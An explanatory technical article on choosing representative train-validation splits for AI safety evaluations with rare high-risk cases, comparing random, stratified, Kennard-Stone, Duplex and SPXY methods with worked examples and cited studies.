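# Representative train-validation splits for AI evaluations with rare high-risk cases

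## Why a random split can miss the cases that matter most

A train-validation split divides labelled cases into two parts. A developer uses the first part to fit something, such as a classifier, and the second to check how well it works on cases that had no influence on it. In AI evaluations, for example, a team that wants to know how often a chatbot receives dangerous requests can seldom read every request, so it trains a risk classifier, writes instructions for a second language model that acts as a judge, or picks a score above which a request goes to a human reviewer. The team then has to check the classifier, judge or threshold on cases it didn't use to create it.

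Most developers split their cases at random, which works well when every kind of case is plentiful. In safety work, the dangerous cases are often few, and they are the reason for the evaluation. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) argues that a system can have excellent average results while rare, severe failures stay hidden, and that the average does not describe what matters when losses have a long tail. Chemists, statisticians and insurance modellers have worked on a related problem for decades, and some of their methods split cases by the distances between them rather than at random. Most of the evidence on these methods comes from those fields, so whether it applies to AI evaluations needs checking point by point.

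Suppose a team has 1,000 requests that users sent to a chatbot. Reviewers have given each request a risk score between 0 and 1, and ten requests score above a threshold that the team fixed in advance. Each case consists of a request's text (the input) and its score (the target, or value to predict). The ten high-risk cases form the tail. The team wants to fit a risk classifier to some of the cases and check it on others. A classifier that marked every request as low-risk would be right 990 times out of 1,000 but useless, because it would miss all ten high-risk cases.

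### Training, validation and test sets

Developers fit a model, a judge or a threshold to the training set, then measure the result on the validation set, which they keep out of the fitting. They usually train several versions and keep the one that does best on the validation set. This makes the winning score too favourable, because part of the winner's lead is luck with those particular cases. To avoid this bias, developers can measure the chosen version on a test set of further cases that they leave untouched until the end and never use to choose between models.

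Xu and Goodacre (2018), in *On Splitting Training and Validation Set*, used simulated data to measure the effect. They built nine datasets of 30, 100 or 1,000 cases, split each in many ways, and compared the validation results with results on 1,000 new cases from the same source. The validation results were generally higher, and the difference was largest in the smallest datasets.

The term "calibration set" is ambiguous. In chemistry it means the training set, as in the title of Galvão and colleagues' 2005 paper on a splitting method, *A method for calibration and validation subset partitioning*. In machine learning it often means a separate group of cases used to set a threshold. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a paper on safety filters for Bangla-language models, describes a small classifier with 1,664 training rows and another 348 for calibration. The developers used those 348 rows to choose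 two cut-offs. The filter refuses a prompt when the estimated probability that it is unsafe reaches 0.43, and sends it for review when the classifier's uncertainty reaches 0.45. By the definition above, these 348 rows are training cases too. Because the cut-offs were chosen to suit them, a detection rate measured on the same rows would overstate how well the filter works.

Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, use separate data for each role in a setting close to the example. Their guardrail is a language model that reads each request and either blocks it or lets it through, and they tune the model's written instructions. They use one set of cases to generate candidate instructions, and a second, which they also call calibration data, to certify which candidates miss few enough attacks and to pick the best of those. They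 use a third set only for the final measurement.

### What chance does to ten cases

The team with 1,000 requests now draws 200 of them at random for validation. On average the draw contains two high-risk cases, since 20% of ten is two. The probability of drawing exactly k of them follows the hypergeometric formula, which describes draws without replacement from a finite pool:

P(k) = C(10, k) × C(990, 200 − k) / C(1000, 200)

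C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. For k = 0, the formula reduces to a product of ten fractions. The first high-risk case stays out of the validation set with probability 800/1000. If it does, the second stays out with probability 799/999, and so on down to 791/991 for the tenth. The product is 0.106, which is the probability that all ten stay out.

| High-risk cases in the validation set | High-risk cases left for training | Probability |
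|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10.6% |
| 1 | 9 | 26.8% |
| 2 | 8 | 30.4% |
| 3 | 7 | 20.2% |
| 4 or more | 6 or fewer | 12.0% |

About one random split in ten puts no high-risk cases in the validation set, and more than a third put at most one there. Another 12% put four or more of the ten in the validation set, which leaves six or fewer for training the classifier.

A lack of high-risk cases in the validation set is easy to overlook in the results. Jawad and colleagues define the missed-attack rate as the number of malicious requests that the guardrail lets through, divided by the number of malicious requests in the set. With no malicious requests, this is zero divided by zero, so the rate is undefined. Overall accuracy can still be calculated, however, and a classifier that marks everything as low-risk would score 100%. With two malicious requests, the missed-attack rate can only be 0%, 50% or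 100%, and even a result of 0% puts only a loose upper bound on the true rate.

If the team holds back 10% of the cases instead of 20%, the chance that the validation set has no high-risk cases rises to about 35%. If it holds back both a validation set and a test set of 200 cases each, the chance that at least one of them has none is about 21%.

Insurance modellers meet a milder form of the same problem, because most policyholders never make a claim and a few make very large ones. In *Starting Off on the Wrong Foot*, Guo, Dong and Quan (2026) simulated losses of this kind and called those above the 97th percentile extreme. They held back 30% of the data, which should have contained 90 extreme losses. Over 100 random splits, it contained 89.86 on average, with a standard deviation of 7.72, or about 9% of the average. In the example with ten high-risk cases, the average is two and the standard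 deviation is about 1.26, or 63% of the average. Random splitting is correct on average in both situations, but a single split can be proportionally much further off when there are only ten high-risk cases.

The team's 1,000 cases are a small sample for measuring the missed-attack rate, because only the ten attacks count towards it. That is fewer cases than in even the smallest dataset Xu and Goodacre tested. They found that with 1,000 cases the choice of splitting method hardly affected the results, but they measured the share of all cases that a model classified correctly, across three classes, so all 1,000 cases counted.

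Another option is five-fold cross-validation, in which the developer divides the cases into five parts, trains on four and checks on the fifth, then repeats this until each part has been used for checking. Every high-risk case is then checked once, and adding up the misses over all five rounds gives a miss rate out of ten cases instead of two. This helps when training takes little time and computing power. However, when the division is random, at least one of the five parts has no high-risk case about 47% of the time, so a developer who averages five separate miss rates may find that at least one can't be calculated. Guo and colleagues add that time and computing budgets may allow only one split or a handful. An evaluation that has to publish a fixed validation set for others to use is also limited to one split.

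### Stratified splits

Statisticians noticed long ago that random draws can be representative on average even when a single draw is not. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, trace the debate back to the 1890s and quote the statistician Stephan, who wrote in 1939 that it is little comfort to "the victim of a poor draw" that the errors even out in the long run. The lasting answer was stratification, which Jerzy Neyman formalized in 1934. It uses what is already known about the groups in a population to guide the random draw.

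In a stratified split, the developer sorts the cases into classes or risk bands and then draws at random within each. For the 1,000 requests, this means drawing two of the ten high-risk cases and 198 of the other 990, so the validation set always has exactly two high-risk cases and the training set has eight. The method takes almost no extra work and is common in AI safety work. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, for example, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) divided the roughly 100,000 examples for their harmful-prompt detector 80/10/10 into training, validation and test sets, stratified by label.

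Stratification fixes how many high-risk cases land on each side of the split, but which ones land there is still random. Suppose that six of the ten high-risk cases ask for help with malicious code, three ask about toxic chemicals, and one asks about a pathogen. There are 45 ways to choose two of them for validation. In 15 of these, a third of the total, both cases concern code, so validation doesn't test the classifier on the other two kinds. In 21, nearly half, the validation set has no chemical case. The pathogen request lands in the validation set 20% of the time, which leaves the classifier no example of its kind to learn from. The other 80% of the time, the classifier trains on that request, but the validation set has no pathogen request to test what it learned. No split can put the one pathogen request in both sets, and a validation set with two high-risk cases can't cover all three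 kinds.

The team could also stratify by kind. At 20%, the three kinds would be due 1.2, 0.6 and 0.2 places, which the team would have to round to one, one and none. In *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022) note that stratifying by more features makes the groups smaller, until the rare ones contain too few cases to sample from. Even with almost 200,000 census records, they used only three features (age, sex and race), which made 54 groups. Stratifying by kind also requires someone to name the kinds beforehand, which is hard when the worry is a kind of dangerous request that nobody has thought of.

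### Two meanings of "representative"

A split can be "representative" in at least two senses that matter here, and these can conflict.

In the first meaning, proportional representation, a subset is representative when it has the same distribution as the whole pool, with rare cases at their natural rate. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard compare it to a model train set, where everything keeps its relative size. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) likewise defines a representative sample as one that contains the key characteristics of a population in similar proportion. In the second meaning, coverage, a subset is representative when it includes some of every kind of case. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard compare this to Noah's Ark, where each species gets a place however common it is outside. Coverage can be measured by how close each case in the pool is to its nearest selected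 case.

We can draw 100 requests as dots on a square sheet of paper, with similar requests close together. In this example, 96 dots form a tight clump in the middle and the other four sit alone, one in each corner.

- Take one dot from the clump and all four corner dots. Every dot on the sheet now has a selected dot on top of it or very near it, so coverage is excellent. But corner dots make up 80% of this subset and 4% of the sheet.
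- Take 24 dots from the clump and one from a corner. Corner dots make up exactly 4% of this subset, as they do on the sheet. Three corners have no selected dot anywhere near them.

AI researchers use both meanings of "representative" when they describe datasets, often without saying which they intend. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard read the 108 papers that introduced new datasets in one track of NeurIPS 2021 and found the coverage sense in 61% of them and the miniature sense in 14%.

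They also compared the two senses in an experiment that predicted people's income from California records in the US census. The rare group was Native Americans, who make up 0.9% of the records, close to the 1% of high-risk requests in the example. They trained one model on a stratified miniature and another on a coverage sample of the same size, in which people with few similar neighbours had a higher chance of selection. The miniature gave nearly the same prediction error as the full training data (0.7915 against 0.7912), while the coverage sample gave an error of 0.8321, about 5% worse. The coverage sample did better on a measure of the gap between the predicted incomes of White and Native American residents (0.16, against 0.24 for the miniature). A second coverage sampling method fell between the two on both measures.

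This fits the idea that coverage helps rare groups but somewhat lowers average performance. It is indirect evidence for safety evaluations, though, because the samples were used to train models rather than test them, and the gap between groups can shrink without the model making fewer mistakes on the rare group.

For the team with 1,000 requests, the two meanings suit different purposes. To estimate how often the classifier will err in ordinary use, the team needs a validation set with natural proportions, or with known proportions it can correct for. To find out whether any kind of dangerous request slips through, it needs coverage of the tail, but deliberately picking cases for coverage gives up many statistical guarantees that assume a random draw. Both kinds of set represent only the pool they came from, so if the 1,000 requests differ from what users will send next year, even a validation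 set that matches them perfectly will differ in the same way.

### A six-case example

Methods that choose cases by distance are easiest to follow on a pool small enough to work through by hand, so the example below has six cases. Each input is a single number x. Real systems need far more numbers per input. Khatri and colleagues, for example, describe each prompt by 4,096 numbers taken from inside a language model. The target y is a risk score, and any score above 0.5 counts as high-risk.

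| Case | Input x | Risk y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 0.9 |
| D | 6 | 0 |
| E | 7 | 1.0 |
| F | 10 | 0 |

C and E are the high-risk cases. If the team holds back two of the six cases at random, there are 15 possible validation sets. Six of them (40%) contain neither C nor E, and eight contain one of the two. The remaining set contains both, which leaves no high-risk case in the training set.

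A stratified split that holds back one high-risk and one low-risk case avoids both extremes and leaves eight possible splits. But the two high-risk cases, C and E, are far apart, and each is closer to a low-risk case than to the other high-risk one. A model that copies the risk of the nearest training case would give the held-back high-risk case a score of zero in all eight splits.

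## Choosing cases by the distance between their inputs

Distance-based methods use a rule to make the choices that a stratified split leaves to chance. They measure how far apart the inputs are and pick cases that are far from one another, aiming to cover the range of inputs. The methods in this section use only the inputs, so a developer can run them before anyone has labelled any cases.

### The Kennard-Stone algorithm

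Kennard and Stone (1969) designed their method for planning experiments. A chemist might have a long list of feasible combinations of temperature, pressure and concentration, but only enough time to try some of them. The method picks combinations one at a time, covering the feasible region evenly at every stage. Chemists later adopted it to divide samples already collected, and they still use it. In *Spectroscopy Analysis with Machine Learning Regression*, for example, Kieling, Baggio and colleagues (2026) used it to hold back soil samples when predicting carbon and nitrogen content from infrared measurements.

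To split a pool of cases, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Measure the distance between every pair of cases, and put the two most distant cases in the training set.
2. For each remaining case, find the distance to the nearest case in the training set.
3. Move the case with the largest such distance into the training set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the training set has the planned size. The cases left over become the validation set.

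Steps 2 and 3 amount to a single formula. If S is the set of cases selected so far and d is the distance between two inputs, then

next case = the j outside S that maximizes min over i in S of d(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The minimum measures how well the selected cases already cover case j, and the maximum picks the case that they cover worst.

In the six-case example, the inputs are A = 0, B = 1, C = 3, D = 6, E = 7 and F = 10, and the team wants four training cases. A and F are the farthest apart, so the team selects them first. The table shows the distance from each remaining case to its nearest selected case.

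| Case | Once A and F are in | Once D is in too |
|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 |
| D | 4 | selected |
| E | 3 | 1 |

D has the largest distance in the first round and C in the second. The training set is therefore A, F, D and C, and the validation set is B and E. Each set has one high-risk case, C in training and E in validation. The algorithm does not guarantee this even split, because it does not use the risk scores.

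The procedure is deterministic except for ties, so two teams with the same pool and the same distance measure will otherwise get the same split. The selections are also nested, so the first 100 picks always include the first 50. This helps when labels are expensive, because a team can label cases in the order of selection and stop when the money runs out.

Dronen, Foltz and Habermehl (2014), in *Effective sampling for large-scale automated writing evaluation systems*, tested Kennard-Stone on student essays, which are closer to chatbot requests than soil samples are. Essay-grading software has to learn from essays that people have graded, and the grading costs $3 to $6 per essay. The researchers described each essay by 28 numbers for features such as grammar and vocabulary, used Kennard-Stone to choose 10 to 100 essays, and trained a linear model on the human scores for those essays. With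 ten essays, the model's correlation with human graders on a fixed test set was 25% to 70% higher than with ten random essays in seven of the nine scoring tasks. In one of the other two it was 33% lower, which they thought might be due to inconsistent grading or to features that missed something the graders cared about. With 100 essays, the advantage was 4% or less in six of the nine tasks.

Distant cases help a linear model because two points far apart determine the slope of a line more precisely than two points close together. Dronen and colleagues warned that the benefit might not carry over to other kinds of model, such as those built from decision trees. They measured how useful the chosen essays were for training, so their experiment doesn't show whether the leftover essays would have made a good validation set.

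### Euclidean and Mahalanobis distance

When each input has several numbers, the developer has to choose how to combine them into one distance. The Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance:

d(xᵢ, xⱼ) = √( Σₐ (xᵢₐ − xⱼₐ)² )

where a runs over the numbers that describe the input. This works badly when the numbers have very different scales. Suppose a team describes each request by its length in characters and by how many chemicals it names. Lengths differ by thousands and chemical counts by a handful, so the Euclidean distance is almost entirely a difference in length.

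The Mahalanobis distance corrects for scale and for overlap between features. One way to compute it, which Stevens and Ramirez-Lopez's *kenStone*, a function in the R package prospectr, offers, starts by re-expressing the inputs along new, uncorrelated axes called principal components. It then divides each squared difference by the variance along that axis:

Hᵢⱼ² = Σₐ (tᵢₐ − tⱼₐ)² / λₐ

Here tᵢₐ is the position of case i on component a, and λₐ is the variance of the pool along that component. The sum runs over the components the developer keeps. If the team added length in words to its description of each request, the Euclidean distance would count length twice, but the Mahalanobis distance would not.

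The Mahalanobis distance gives a component along which the cases hardly differ the same weight as one along which they differ a great deal. If the minor components contain mostly noise, that noise can decide which case counts as the farthest, so the choice of cases can depend on how many components are included. There is little evidence on which distance is better for splitting. In *A Comparative Evaluation of Sample Selection Algorithms for Multivariate Calibration*, Sow, Sangaré and colleagues (2026) used Kennard-Stone to divide 58 paracetamol tablets and found about 5% lower validation error with the Mahalanobis distance. But each distance produced its own validation set of about 12 tablets, so some of the difference in error may come from which tablets were in each set.

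### How good is the coverage?

The *covering radius* of a selection is the largest distance from any case to its nearest selected case. After the algorithm has picked A, F and D in the example, the case farthest from the selection is C, three units from both A and D, so the covering radius is 3. The k-centre problem is the task of choosing k cases so that the covering radius is as small as possible. In the lecture notes *k-Center Clustering and Gonzalez's Algorithm*, Mount (2025) compares it to placing k coffee shops so that no customer has too far to travel.

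The k-centre problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large instance exactly in a reasonable time. Gonzalez (1985), in *Clustering to Minimize the Maximum Intercluster Distance*, analysed a shortcut that starts with any case and repeatedly adds the case farthest from those already selected. Kennard-Stone is this farthest-first rule started from one case in the most distant pair. The second pick is then the other case in that pair, and later picks follow the max-min formula above. The rule is greedy because it takes the farthest case at each step and never replaces an earlier pick.

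The covering radius of this greedy selection is at most twice the best possible. The proof is short, and this version follows Mount's.

Let r be the covering radius after k picks, and let p be a case at distance r from its nearest selected case. Then p and the k selected cases form a set of k + 1 cases, any two of which are at least r apart. For p and a selected case, this follows from the choice of p. For two selected cases, p was still available when the rule picked the later one, and p was at least r from every case selected before it. The rule picks the farthest available case, so the later case was also at least r from every case selected before it.

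Now take any other choice of k cases, and let r* be its covering radius. Match each of our k + 1 cases to the nearest of these k centres. There are more cases than centres, so at least two cases, u and v, must share a centre c. Each is within r* of c. By the triangle inequality, which says that a detour is never shorter than the direct route,

r ≤ d(u, v) ≤ d(u, c) + d(c, v) ≤ 2r*

This holds for every choice of k centres, including the best one, so r is at most twice the best possible radius.

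In the six-case example, the greedy choice of three cases has a covering radius of 3, while B, D and F would have given 2. With four chosen, the greedy radius is 1, the smallest possible. The greedy radius can be exactly twice the best one. If four cases lie at 0, 1, 2 and 4 and the algorithm may pick two, it takes 0 and 4, which leaves the case at 2 two units from the nearest pick. Picking 1 and 4 would leave every case within one unit. Gonzalez proved his result for a closely related measure, the largest distance between two cases in the same group. He also showed that no fast method can guarantee a factor below two unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

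The guarantee holds only for distances that obey the triangle inequality. The Euclidean and Mahalanobis distances do, but one minus the cosine similarity, which is often used to compare neural network embeddings, does not. The guarantee also applies only to coverage, not to proportional representation.

The main practical problem is memory. A pool of n cases has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which comes to 499,500 for 1,000 requests but about 5 billion for 100,000. At eight bytes per distance, the larger table takes 40 gigabytes. Eigenvector's *Kennardstone*, a function in a commercial data-analysis package, computes the whole table once and reuses it. Mount's version stores only each case's distance to the nearest selected case and updates it after every pick. This saves memory but little time when 80% of the pool goes into training, because it still computes almost as many distances. Finding the most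 distant pair also requires comparing every case with every other. *Decision making via semi-supervised machine learning techniques* (2016) recommends starting from the case closest to the mean instead, and the factor of two still holds because the proof works for any starting case.

### Duplex

Kennard-Stone selects a spread-out training set and leaves the remaining cases for validation. In the earlier example of a sheet of paper with 96 dots clumped in the middle and one in each corner, its first five picks are the four corners and then one dot from the clump, which is the high-coverage subset already described. With 80 picks, the training set includes all four corners, so the 20 validation dots all come from the clump. A team can't test how its model handles unusual cases with this validation set.

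The same thing could happen with the 1,000 requests. If the ten high-risk requests all lay far from every other request and from each other, Kennard-Stone would put all ten in a training set of 800 every time, whereas a random split would do so about one time in ten. If the algorithm picked the 200 validation cases instead, all ten would go to validation, leaving none for training.

Duplex deals with this by building both sets at once. Snee (1977), in *Validation of Regression Models*, credits the algorithm to Kennard and recommends it when no obvious variable, such as time, suggests how to divide the data. Chatbot requests arrive with dates, so they often don't meet that condition. A team that wants to know how well its classifier will do next month may learn more by training on older requests and validating on newer ones.

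Stevens and Ramirez-Lopez's *DUPLEX algorithm for calibration sampling*, another prospectr function, documents the steps:

1. Put the two most distant cases in the training set.
2. Put the two most distant of the remaining cases in the validation set.
3. Give the training set the remaining case that is farthest from its nearest training case.
4. Give the validation set the remaining case that is farthest from its nearest validation case, and keep alternating.

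On the sheet of dots, one pair of opposite corners goes to training and the other pair to validation, so both sets contain unusual cases. The prospectr function makes the two sets equal in size. A team that wanted an 800/200 split could alternate between the sets until validation had 200 cases, then put the rest in training.

Of the six cases, Duplex first puts A and F in training. B and E are the farthest apart of the remaining cases, at six units, so they go to validation. D is four units from its nearest training case and C only three, so D goes to training and C to validation. Both high-risk cases are therefore in validation, and the model is trained on A, F and D, which all have risk scores of zero.

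Sow and colleagues describe a different version, in which the first two cases go to opposite sets. If A starts in training and F in validation, the training set ends up as A, E and C and the validation set as F, B and D. Swapping A and F at the start swaps the finished sets. The two high-risk cases end up in the same set either way, so the arbitrary placement of A and F decides which set has no high-risk cases. A team that reports a Duplex split therefore needs to say which version it used.

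### Sphere exclusion and clustering

In sphere exclusion, the developer chooses a radius instead of a number of cases. In a basic version, the developer puts one case in the training set and every other case within that radius in the validation set, then picks a case outside all the spheres so far and repeats until none is left. With a radius of 1.5, working through the six cases from left to right puts A, C, D and F in training. B and E go to validation because B is within 1.5 of A and E is within 1.5 of D. This gives the same split as Kennard-Stone.

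In *Predictive QSAR modeling based on diversity sampling of experimental datasets*, Golbraikh and Tropsha (2002) used three algorithms of this kind to split data for models that predict a molecule's biological activity from its structure. They argued that a good split should meet three criteria: the test cases are close to training cases, the training cases are close to test cases, and the training set is diverse. An isolated case, such as the single pathogen request, violates the first criterion if it is in the test set and the second if it is in the training set. Basic sphere exclusion always puts such a case in training, so the team never finds out whether its classifier would have caught it without having trained on it.

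Clustering methods group similar cases, then select from each group. In the version that Sow and colleagues attribute to Naes, the k-means algorithm divides the pool into as many clusters as the team wants training cases, and the case nearest each cluster's centre goes into training. Dronen and colleagues also tested this kind of selection and observed that it leaves out cases at the edge of the pool, because a more central case is nearly always closer to the cluster's centre. An isolated case gets into training only if it has a cluster to itself, which is more likely when there are many clusters. With four clusters, the six cases would be grouped as A with B, C alone, D with E, and F alone. D and E are equally close to the centre of their cluster, so whether E goes into training or validation depends on how the tie is broken.

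### Outliers and faulty cases

Farthest-first selection picks the most unusual cases first, regardless of why they are unusual. Suppose an upload error turns a harmless request into gibberish, which enters the example as a seventh case, G, with an input value of 40. Kennard-Stone now starts with A and G, then adds F and then D, filling the four training places. G displaces C, and the training set has no high-risk cases because both are in validation.

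Experiments with images show the same behaviour on a larger scale. *A Wholistic View of Continual Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) used greedy k-centre selection to choose training images for a neural network. From clean data, the method picked unusual images, such as an overexposed sunset and cars half hidden by bushes. When the pool included corrupted images, it picked noisy, blurred and distorted ones. The network performed poorly when trained on small selections from either pool.

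Methods that compare only inputs ignore labels, so a wrong label does not make a case more likely to be selected. But the algorithm is sure to select outlying cases, and their labels may well be less reliable than average, because gibberish and half-finished requests are hard for reviewers to score. If the distance also includes the target, a wrong label can make an ordinary case look extreme.

*Greedy Strategy Works for k-Center Clustering with Outliers and Coreset Construction* (2019) notes that outliers can make the result of the ordinary greedy rule arbitrarily bad, and proposes drawing a small random sample from the farthest group of cases instead of taking the single farthest one. *Randomized Greedy Algorithms and Composable Coreset for k-Center Clustering with Outliers* (2023) takes a similar approach, with a group slightly larger than the expected number of outliers. It allows the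 outliers to be anywhere, including where an attacker has placed them. Attackers are a realistic concern for a pool of user requests, because under plain Kennard-Stone anyone who sends a strange enough request can guarantee it a place in the training set.

*Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) used the k-centre rule to choose which images people should label, and let the algorithm leave a fixed number of cases uncovered. Kieling and colleagues removed outlying soil measurements during preprocessing.

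All these repairs treat distant cases as probable errors. That makes sense for soil measurements, where a strange reading often comes from a faulty instrument. In a safety evaluation, a request unlike any other may be gibberish or a new kind of attack, and its distance from the other requests doesn't show which. If the team with 1,000 requests let the algorithm leave ten uncovered, those ten could be all of its high-risk requests. It would be safer to have a person read the few dozen most distant requests and remove only the broken ones.

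### Crowded regions and near-copies

Kennard-Stone spreads its picks evenly over the input space, regardless of how many cases each region contains. *Decision making via semi-supervised machine learning techniques* describes the result as a flat distribution. The training set therefore underrepresents common kinds of request and overrepresents rare ones. The validation set has the opposite bias and consists mostly of common requests with a close neighbour in training, so its error rate does not estimate the error rate in ordinary use.

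Attackers often send the same request many times with small changes in wording, and these near-copies cause another problem. Once Kennard-Stone selects one copy, the others are very close to a selected case and become low priorities for selection, so they tend to end up in validation. The classifier is then tested on requests that are nearly identical to ones in its training data. To prevent this, both prospectr functions let the user mark related cases as a group. When the algorithm selects one member, the rest of the group goes to the same set. The team has to identify the groups itself, for example by user account or attack template.

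### High-risk requests that look ordinary

Input-based methods help with rare high-risk cases only if those cases have unusual inputs, and often they don't. A request to write a phishing email can share most of its words with a request to write a staff warning about phishing. Many harmless requests, such as one for a poem in an invented language, are far from all other requests.

In the six-case example, Kennard-Stone put C and E on opposite sides, but suppose any two of the six were equally likely to be the high-risk cases. The split A, F, D, C against B, E separates eight of the 15 possible pairs, the same number as any other split of four against two, so it does no better than a random split. Likewise, if risk is unrelated to the inputs among the 1,000 requests, the number of high-risk requests that Kennard-Stone leaves for validation follows the same probabilities as in a random split,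 including the 10.6% chance of none.

D and E are the hardest pair for any of these methods. Their inputs are one unit apart, as close as any two cases in the pool, but their risk scores are 0 and 1.0. Once D is in the training set, Kennard-Stone treats E as well covered.

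## Adding the target to the distance

A distance that also counts the difference in risk would separate D and E. Galvão, Araujo and colleagues (2005), in *A method for calibration and validation subset partitioning*, proposed such a distance for chemistry, where the input is typically an infrared spectrum and the target is a measured property of the sample. They called the method SPXY, for sample set partitioning based on joint x-y distances.

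### The joint distance

SPXY divides the input distance by its largest value in the pool, does the same with the target distance, and adds the two:

d(i, j) = dₓ(i, j) / max dₓ + dᵧ(i, j) / max dᵧ

Here dₓ is the Euclidean distance between two inputs, dᵧ is the absolute difference between two targets, and each maximum is over all pairs of cases. Each term therefore lies between 0 and 1. The method then applies Kennard-Stone selection with this joint distance instead of the input distance.

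In the six-case example, the largest input distance is 10 and the largest target difference is 1.0. D and E are 1/10 + 1.0/1.0 = 1.1 apart. C and E, the two high-risk cases, are 4/10 + 0.1/1.0 = 0.5 apart, so E is now closer to C than to D.

The target is added to the distance because Kennard-Stone can cover the inputs well and still leave the extreme targets out of training. DataSplits' *SPXY and MDKS*, the documentation of a splitting package, notes that the fitted model then extrapolates poorly to targets outside the range it was trained on.

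SPXY needs a label for every case before the split, so a team can't use it to decide which cases to label. It also needs more memory than Kennard-Stone if the program stores both tables of distances. DataSplits has a version that stores neither table, but it took 445 milliseconds instead of 14 on 1,000 cases.

### The diesel experiment

Galvão and colleagues tested SPXY on 170 diesel samples from petrol stations in Recife, Brazil. They described each sample by 1,431 numbers derived from its near-infrared spectrum, and predicted its density and the temperatures at which 10% and 90% of it had evaporated.

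The researchers first drew 50 samples at random as a test set. They then divided the other 120 into 70 for training and 50 for validation, using random splitting, Kennard-Stone or SPXY. Their model was partial least squares regression, which compresses the spectrum into a few combined variables and predicts the property from those. They used the validation set to choose how many combined variables to keep. Their fourth option was cross-validation on all 120 samples instead of a fixed validation set.

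They repeated the procedure with five test sets and tried five random splits for each, so that the result for random splitting would not depend on one lucky or unlucky draw. The table gives the typical error on the test sets, measured as root mean square error.

| Property | Random split | Kennard-Stone | Cross-validation | SPXY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density (kg/m³) | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 10% evaporation temperature (°C) | 5.4 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.3 |
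| 90% evaporation temperature (°C) | 4.4 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 4.0 |

SPXY had the lowest error for both temperatures, but its advantage was statistically significant only for the 90% evaporation temperature, where its error was 9% below that of random splitting and 15% below that of Kennard-Stone. Even that result is weaker than it looks, because five test sets of 50 make 250 predictions and there were only 170 samples, so some samples must have counted more than once.

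The experiment measured whether SPXY leads to a better model, and the random test set made the comparison fair. It didn't measure whether the error on the SPXY validation set matched the error on the test set, which is what a team checking a risk classifier needs to know. The researchers also didn't report separate errors for the samples with the most extreme properties.

### SPXY and Duplex on the six cases

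These are the joint distances between all pairs of the six cases:

| | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| B | | 1.1 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| C | | | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| D | | | | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| E | | | | | 1.3 |

To choose four training cases, SPXY starts with A and E, which are 1.7 apart. It then picks F, which is 1.0 from its nearest selected case, compared with 0.6 for D, 0.5 for C and 0.1 for B. It picks C last, at 0.5, because D is now only 0.4 from F. The training set is A, E, F and C, which leaves B and D for validation. Both high-risk cases are in training, so the team can't calculate a missed-attack rate.

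Duplex can use the same joint distance. A and E go to training. Of the remaining four, C and F are farthest apart, at 1.6, and go to validation. D is 0.6 from its nearest training case and B is only 0.1 from its own, so D goes to training and B goes to validation. The training set is then A, D and E, the validation set is B, C and F, and each has one high-risk case.

| Method | Distance | Training set | Validation set | High-risk cases in validation |
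|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kennard-Stone | input | A, F, D, C | B, E | E |
| Duplex | input | A, F, D | B, E, C | C and E |
| SPXY | joint | A, E, F, C | B, D | none |
| Duplex | joint | A, E, D | C, F, B | C |

The target term puts high-risk cases far from the rest, so the algorithm picks them early. SPXY puts every pick in training, whereas Duplex puts alternate picks in validation. On the SPXY validation set, a model that copies the risk of the nearest training case would raise one false alarm, on D. On the Duplex validation set, it would raise a false alarm on F and miss a high-risk case by giving C a score of zero.

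Six hand-picked cases can't establish a general result, and Kennard-Stone without the target also happened to separate C and E. But if every target is 0 or 1, each class has at least two cases, and no two inputs coincide exactly, Duplex with the target included in the distance puts at least one high-risk case in each set. Under these conditions, any two cases from different classes are more than 1 apart, and any two from the same class are at most 1 apart. The most distant pair therefore contains one case from each class, and so does the most distant pair among the rest. Duplex puts the first pair in training and the second in validation. The version that Sow and colleagues describe, in which the first two cases go to opposite sets, has the same property.

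SPXY offers no such protection. If any two of the six cases could be the high-risk pair, there are 15 possible pairs. With targets of 0 and 1, SPXY puts both high-risk cases in training for eight of those pairs and splits only four between training and validation. For the other three, the result depends on how ties are broken.

The four pairs that SPXY separates lie close together. When the targets are 0 and 1 and training already has a case from each class, a high-risk case's nearest neighbour in training is always another high-risk case. SPXY therefore leaves a high-risk case for validation only if training already contains a similar one. Among the 1,000 chatbot requests, the single pathogen request would probably go to training, while a reworded copy of a malicious-code request might be left for validation.

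Grouping known copies prevents this, as it does with Kennard-Stone. *Non-Destructive Quantitative Analysis of Grape Components Based on Visible–Near-Infrared/Shortwave–Near-Infrared Spectroscopy and Chemometrics* describes an SPXY split of 180 spectra in which the researchers kept the three spectra from each grape variety in the same set.

### Putting a weight on the target

The original formula gives inputs and targets equal weight. *Weighted SPXYE (WSPXYE) and Its Application to Transfer Set Selection* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2021) lets the user set the weights, so that Kennard-Stone and SPXY become special cases. With only inputs and targets, this means multiplying the target term by a number w, which is 0 for Kennard-Stone and 1 for SPXY. As w grows, the selection depends less on the inputs, until it only spreads the training set across the range of risk scores.

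In the six-case example, SPXY gives the same split as Kennard-Stone at any w below 0.1, with C in training and E in validation. At any w above 0.1, it puts both in training, so raising the weight further doesn't help. Duplex leaves both in validation at w = 0 but separates them at every w above about 0.11.

Equal weights in the formula don't guarantee equal influence either. Adding the gibberish request G, with an input value of 40, would raise the largest input distance from 10 to 40. Every input difference among the original six would shrink to a quarter of its size, which has the same effect on their distances as setting w to 4. An extreme target has the opposite effect, making differences between the other targets almost disappear. When inputs have many dimensions, as embeddings do, the target term can dominate even without an outlier.

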